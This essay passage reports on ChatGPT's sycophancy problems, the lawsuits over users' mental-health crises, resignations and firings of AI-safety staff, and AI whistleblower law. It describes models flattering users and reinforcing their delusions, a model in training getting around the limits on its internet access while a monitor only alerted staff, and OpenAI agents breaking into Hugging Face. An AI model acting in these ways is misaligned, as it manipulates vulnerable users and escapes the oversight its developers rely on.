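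In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company said it had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance, according to Fortune (2025). Outside tests partly supported this. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a clear improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

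Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, led an analysis of a sample of conversations after the release. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The analysis does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms or the attachment.

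Altman had described the people at risk as a very small percentage of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

Percentages this small are almost invisible in an A/B test. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and 0.15% of them, or 150 people, become strongly attached. If all 150 start coming back every day, the daily return rate rises by up to 0.15 percentage points, and their attachment looks like a slight improvement in the test results.

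OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents. It launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reported that Common Sense Media tested it with more than 4,000 prompts and still judged it an unacceptable risk. Researchers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on new accounts linked to parents, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Older accounts with weeks of such conversations did trigger some alerts. ChatGPT failed to direct teenagers to suitable help in more than a quarter of the scenarios where experts had intended it to, and reminded them to take breaks less often than it should have.

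### What stayed the same

The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, which staff called GG, also had a sycophancy problem. It had been the default since late March, and OpenAI publicly described it as more balanced. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

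HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't account for conversations that went on for weeks that spring and summer, when some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

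OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February 2026, saying that few people still used it. Fortune (2026) reported the company's figure of 0.1% of users a day and estimated this at about 100,000 people. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that the company was also retiring the model because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

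Some users had good reason to be upset. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Meanwhile, the Human Line Project, a support group, had gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. That alone doesn't prove GPT-4o was worse than other models, since it was the default in the most popular chatbot for more than a year.

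OpenAI soon faced pressure to increase use again. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This does not show that OpenAI went back to training on thumbs-ups, since a company can also gain users by making its product more useful. But managers who think a less flattering model is losing users have a reason to make the next one friendlier.

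That same month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Users could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI was preparing to lift the ban that had followed the Replika dispute, in effect adopting the view of the employees who had argued in 2020 that adults should decide for themselves.

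### What the companies publish about engagement

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also looked at whether people returned, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits sometimes do show that, but the study with MIT gave OpenAI a reason to doubt it for its heaviest users. Advertising in ChatGPT has since given the company another reason to want people to stay.

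OpenAI's rules for the model itself are stricter. By July 2025 its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and said the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also tells the model to avoid sycophancy and not to foster excessive engagement or reliance.

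These rules cover what a model should do in a conversation, but outsiders can't learn from them how much weight the company gives to thumbs-ups in training, or to return visits when it chooses between versions. HH broke OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI released it because it did well on the other measures.

### What the lawsuits have disclosed

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began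 years before he used it. The two sides' figures don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and still do harm in the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Seven more suits followed that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Of the allegations about internal warnings, this one is closest to the worry about training on human approval. If it is true, someone at OpenAI identified the problem before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, almost a year before HH.

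Later plaintiffs have quoted a different kind of warning, about how OpenAI treated safety. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement and encourage emotional dependency. As evidence that the company knew of the danger, it cites a statement by OpenAI's safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes the same quotation. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, says ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a weeks-long delusion that ended in a suicide attempt, which he survived.

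The statement was public, and it came from a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI smarter than people. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, quoted a private email with a similar message. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Jan Leike, the head of that team, told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. The email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had heard a serious complaint about their priorities, but it isn't evidence that Leike had warned them about flattery.

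Florida also alleges that before GPT-4o's original launch, OpenAI tested it for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before a rival Google model, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state cites the catastrophic-risk team's admission that its work had been "squeezed". The April 2025 update, by contrast, failed because the release process did not include a sycophancy test.

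Another warning concerned a single user. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that GPT-4o had reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. She said that OpenAI's safety systems had shut down his account, but an employee restored it a day later, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She reported him to OpenAI herself that November. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, OpenAI called her report serious and then sent nothing further. Police arrested him in January.

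On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of calling harmful products safe. The states argue that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion manipulate users and make them dependent, much as other states had argued about Meta's design choices. They also cite whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

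The best evidence that OpenAI's staff warned about flattery before the April update still appears to be what employees told the Times. The private cases have moved slowly. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them in January 2026, partly so that the plaintiffs could share discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Those lawyers could ask for the Model Behavior team's Slack messages. Knowing when the messages were sent and who read them would help settle which account of the April warning is right.

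## Resignations over AI, and the contracts and laws that shape them, 2024–2026

The public knows about the Model Behavior team's objections because employees talked to reporters, but it knows about many other disputes at AI companies because someone left and explained why. How much people can explain when they leave depends on their contracts, their finances and the law. Most of those who gave reasons for leaving from 2024 to 2026 feared catastrophe. The main exception is Zoë Hitzig, who resigned over advertising and the incentive to increase engagement.

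### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike then posted "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. Three days later Leike explained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that products had come before safety. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and spread its work across other groups.

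Leike's complaint, like most of those around it, was about preparing for superintelligence rather than about approval signals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted the departures since November 2023, though OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

Aschenbrenner disputed this. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that the company's HR department had warned him after he raised security concerns with the board, and that OpenAI later told him it had fired him for raising them. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document that contained sensitive information, which he denied. Outsiders could not verify his account, but *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the dispute, concluded that if it was true, OpenAI had retaliated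 against a whistleblower.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, explained his reasons more fully to Fortune that August. He thought the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but was not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company published. His concerns began before November 2023, when the board fired Altman, he returned within days, and three directors focused on safety lost their seats. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

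Most employees seemed content under OpenAI's new board, and people still competed for jobs there, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* That could mean few of them shared Kokotajlo's worries. It could also be the effect Hirschman described, in which a group looks more contented once its critics have left.

### Shares in exchange for silence

When Kokotajlo left, he had nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares that already belonged to him. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which would have forbidden him to criticise the company. He refused, although he risked losing the equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use his case to show how little the law protected him.

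Employers often offer departing staff extra money in return for not criticising the company, and someone who refuses is no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, so those who refused could lose most of their savings. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed.

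Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, days after Leike resigned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Later that month the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

OpenAI may have kept another form of pressure. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, a critic of the company, maintained that as of July 2025 OpenAI had not given up its power to bar former employees from ever selling. If so, someone in Kokotajlo's position could own $2 million in shares and be unable to turn any of them into cash. Even if OpenAI never used this power, the possibility could make employees hesitate to criticise it.

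### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. William Saunders, who had left the superalignment team that year, told The Atlantic that the companies were behaving "in a way that is really not in the public interest". beSpacific excerpted the article as *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*.

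The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
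2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, and let employees discuss risks with the public and those same bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed.

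The last request would require the most of a company, because an employee who decided that the other ways had failed could publish material useful to competitors. It resembles De George's view that engineers should first try every channel inside the company, but De George also wanted them to have convincing documents. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline. A company hotline meets only part of the second request, because its reports do not go to a regulator or an independent body.

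The risks named in the letter ranged from inequality and manipulation to human extinction. A researcher worried about a manipulative chatbot could therefore have relied on these commitments, though most of the later debate was about losing control of AI.

### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig was a researcher at OpenAI for two years, where she helped shape how it built and priced its models and guided some of its early safety policies. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

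Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run, but she objects to advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT. They have confided their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She thinks a company that sells such advertising could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

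OpenAI had promised to label the ads, put them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these promises but doubted that later ones would, because advertising would give the company a strong reason to override the rules. She recalled that Facebook had once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, and had gradually abandoned both under pressure from a business that rewarded engagement.

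Flattery that brings users back more often is much more profitable when those users see ads. Suppose one person pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, another uses a free version with ads, and flattery leads both to send twice as many messages. OpenAI earns nothing more from the subscriber, whose extra messages raise its computing costs, but it can show the other person about twice as many ads.

OpenAI's principles ruled out optimising for engagement solely to earn more from advertising. Because of the word "solely", the company could still pursue daily users in order to grow, and earn more from advertising as a result. Hitzig thought the principles might already be eroding. She cited reports that OpenAI was optimising for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic", and argued that this could make people feel more dependent on AI for support.

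Although she had worked at OpenAI, she based this part of her argument on an inference from what others had reported, and did not describe any meeting, test or document she had seen. She also did not describe raising the matter inside the company before she left. Ads can't explain the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI released more than nine months before it began testing them. She predicted that a company already tempted to pursue return visits would find that temptation harder to resist once it sold advertising. The public already knew about sycophancy by then, but her warning about how ads might affect it was early.

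Hitzig proposed three ways to keep ChatGPT affordable without relying on the company's good intentions to protect users. Businesses that use AI to do work people once did could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income households. OpenAI could keep the ads but give binding power over conversational data to a board that includes independent experts and user representatives. Or users could put their data in a trust or cooperative. She cited MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

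The surcharge comes closest to removing the motive she feared. The board and the cooperative would limit what advertisers could do with people's confessions, but neither would have a say in how OpenAI uses approval signals. The board would also need that say to deal with flattery.

OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News requested comment for *AI safety shake-up*, though it had earlier said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue.

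### What Mrinank Sharma did not say

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had his last day at the company on 9 February 2026, within days of Hitzig's essay. He posted his farewell letter to colleagues on Twitter and later published it with a short introduction as *Why I Left Anthropic*.

Sharma had worked more directly on the problem of approval than anyone else who resigned publicly. He was the first author of the 2023 paper on sycophancy, and he listed "understanding AI sycophancy and its causes" among the things he was glad to have done in two years at the company. He had also built defences against people using AI to make biological weapons and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. His final project was about how AI assistants might "make us less human or distort our humanity".

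His letter gives little support for the idea that he left over sycophancy. "The world is in peril," he wrote, and not only from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He then wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in wider society, and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

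Sharma did not say what those pressures were or where they came from. He did not name a decision he disagreed with, a model that Anthropic released too soon, or a warning that managers ignored. He did not accuse the company of training Claude to please people. Most of what he wrote about Anthropic was affectionate, and he praised its willingness to make difficult decisions. He planned to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and work with groups and communities. The letter could be read as a protest against commercial pressure, as many read it, as a sign that he had finished what he came to do and wanted a different life, or as both.

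A footnote gives a reason for some of the vagueness. Sharma had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and the other about using transparency and accountability within Anthropic to strengthen its safety mission. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. These agreements differ from OpenAI's old exit terms. Nothing in the footnote suggests that Anthropic threatened his shares or forbade him to criticise it, and most companies have good reasons to keep internal papers private. But the effect on readers is much the same, because he could not publish the evidence behind his unease.

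Scripps News, which covered the two resignations together, quoted no reply from Anthropic. Sharma said he would be silent for a while.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He objected only to the risk of catastrophe, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race that they justified by believing no rival would be as responsible.

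Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering a common suspicion that AI companies talk about doom to make their products sound powerful. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have lowered the value of those shares.

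Coxon presented no evidence of wrongdoing and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models, just as those models were becoming harder to monitor and better at recognising tests. Axios called him a whistleblower, a term usually used for someone who takes evidence of wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public. His post was closer to what Hirschman called exit in public protest. It drew more than 115 million views, and two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported parts of it.

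Nolan's article quotes no official reply from Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI's abilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

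It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced Amodei's essay, which also followed two events in July. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Still, it is rare for a chief executive to publish an argument for slowing down within a week of an employee's resignation, as Amodei did.

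### Chloé Bakalar and David Robinson

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, had left in July after less than a year, and the news came out in August. She had worked on how to build models ethically, how people interact with them, and whether machines could be conscious. Before joining OpenAI, she had been chief ethicist at Meta.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* called Chloe Bakalar the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave. She gave no public reason, and there are no good grounds for guessing one. Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) shows how different the other departures were. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the analysis of ChatGPT users in distress, left during a reorganisation that brought safety and research teams closer together. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had no single reason for leaving and thought he could now pursue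 the company's mission from outside. OpenAI responded to questions about Bakalar by saying that several teams share its ethics work, which may be true, but none of them had a full-time ethicist after she left.

David Robinson, whose departure from OpenAI became public in early October, explained why he left. He had led the safety team's work on transparency. According to *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he spent three and a half years at the company, led the writing of its current framework for preparing for severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches.

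Robinson argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this was becoming too dangerous. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that the company now needs "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As an example, he said that after OpenAI tightened its controls following the summer's incidents, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system, which should have stopped the model automatically, only alerted staff.

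This warning about catastrophe recalls Parnas's point that nobody could repair a missile shield during an attack. Trial and error is less obviously reckless when the problem is flattery, since OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update within days, but trial and error works only for harm that shows up quickly.

### Dismissals that outsiders can't judge

Some critics were dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denied the discrimination. Of the disputed dismissals, this one relates most closely to the worries about chatbots and vulnerable users, but outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

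On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had pressed to keep AI systems' workings visible and open to outside scrutiny. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

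Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages. OpenAI's security team had asked to see their personal phones. The three denied breaking any rules. OpenAI needs to protect its designs, but safety researchers also need to talk to evaluators, so the case depends on exactly what the three shared. Meanwhile, colleagues who want to consult outsiders have reason to be nervous.

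### California's whistleblower law

California has since passed a law intended to make such warnings safer. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

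According to CalMatters, the largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell all employees about their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These requirements give employees some of what the Right to Warn letter asked for.

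The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". Luskin (2025) objected in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most of a company's staff. Luskin also criticised the remedies. A court can order a company to stop retaliating and can award legal fees, but the law does not specify back pay or damages.

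A report must also concern a "catastrophic risk" or a breach of the Act itself. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
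- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A warning about flattery would almost never qualify for protection. Even if ChatGPT had caused every mental health crisis that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among its users, the crises happened in separate conversations over months, so they were not a single incident, and flattery is not on the list. The people most likely to notice it would often be unprotected too, because jobs like those on the Model Behavior team have little to do with weapons and cyberattacks.

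Sharma's work on bioterrorism probably would have made him a covered employee. He could then have taken his two documents to the attorney general despite his confidentiality agreement, if he had reasonable cause to think they revealed a catastrophic risk. The law would not have let him post them online. It also would not clearly have protected a conversation with METR or Greenblatt, because outside researchers are not among the people who can receive protected reports.

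California's older laws also protect employees in any job who report that their employer is breaking the law. For now, an employee who reports that a chatbot is too flattering is describing a bad product more than an offence. If the states now suing OpenAI persuade a court that sycophancy can be an illegal business practice, that employee would have a much stronger claim to protection.

### European rules and the bill in Congress

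European law also protects reports of illegal conduct, but it covers more people and more kinds of harm. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers, contractors, job applicants and former employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In most cases people must report to the company or an authority before going public. They can go straight to the public if, for example, the danger is imminent or they would face retaliation for reporting to an authority.

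The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to do so. A warning that a chatbot keeps lonely teenagers talking by feeding their delusions might therefore qualify. Flattery is less clearly "purposefully" manipulative if it emerges from training on thumbs-up ratings without anyone asking for it. EU consumer and data protection law may offer firmer ground. These laws are unlikely to help much in a dispute between a researcher in San Francisco and an American employer.

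US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the industry who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. Companies could not force them into private arbitration.

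| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force | Pending |
| Who is covered | Employees who handle the gravest risks | Most people who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks, breaches of the Act | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Security weaknesses, illegal acts, specific dangers |
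| Flattery or dependence | Almost never | If it probably breaks one of those laws | If the danger to health is specific enough |

Sayidali and colleagues think the federal standard suits AI better because so many of the dangers AI poses are still legal. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, but the bill probably would have.

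The hardest requirement for a warning about approval signals to meet is that the danger be "specific". A complaint that a model is too agreeable would probably fail, but a report that it tells people who hear voices that they are right to stop taking their medication, with the conversations attached, might qualify as a danger to public health. Supporters of the bill have chatbots in mind. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites sycophancy that encourages delusions as an example of why the law is needed. But the bill protects people who disclose information, so someone like Hitzig, who mostly argued from published reports, would gain little from it.

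Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried and failed to get the Senate to pass his own bill without a full vote.

A separate proposal in the House could replace state laws on the safety of the most powerful models, including California's. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the proposal's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a vote in December was possible. The proposal came from a draft package that had its own whistleblower protections, so employees' rights would depend on which protections survived.

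## The reasons for staying, and whether they hold up

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several colleagues agreed with his warning but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* observed that Coxon and Hubinger accepted the same reasoning about the danger but made opposite decisions about where to work.

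Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He said many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he does safety research there because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three were talking about losing control of AI. People can give similar reasons for staying to work on flattery and dependence, though some of those reasons are more or less convincing there.

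The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already set out a much longer defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), where he explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks none of them has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not let any of them continue. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't sure.

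In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. People kept signing, so the reported totals differ. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, thezvi soon counted 1,224, and Willison gave 1,324. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening.

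Signing the letter took little defiance, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign withheld their names. In the comments, Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was adding to the race, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. Soares said that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately. Coxon also signed the letter and resigned six weeks later.

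By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were now debating whether to stop, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

### Influence from inside

Marks hopes to make a difference, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a version of this reason that he could in principle disprove. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he told interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. It would be hard for him to know whether it does, because an employee's papers and tests matter only if they change what the company does.

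In the cases that have become public, employees sometimes changed what their company did and sometimes didn't. Facebook's staff got the company to stop rewarding angry faces. OpenAI's Model Behavior team noticed that a new version of ChatGPT was too flattering, but managers released it anyway. In the November report, several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety. If hundreds of worried people, including chief scientists, have not been able to slow a company down, one more may not make much difference.

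On the other side, OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Worried staff may have contributed to these decisions, but a summer of break-ins by AI agents may have too, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit, have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort. He thinks many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that companies fear staff who come to see them as "the bad guys" will be harder to keep. This is a good argument for staying if the employee is willing to leave, since someone who would never resign has less to bargain with, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

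Carlsmith at least said in advance what might make him leave. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only his public writing about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else as long as he spoke for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. The arrangement has survived one real test, in March 2026, when he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, about holding back the technology his employer sells. Its publication shows that he could still speak, but whether anyone at the company acted on it is harder to establish.

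### George and the weapons laboratory

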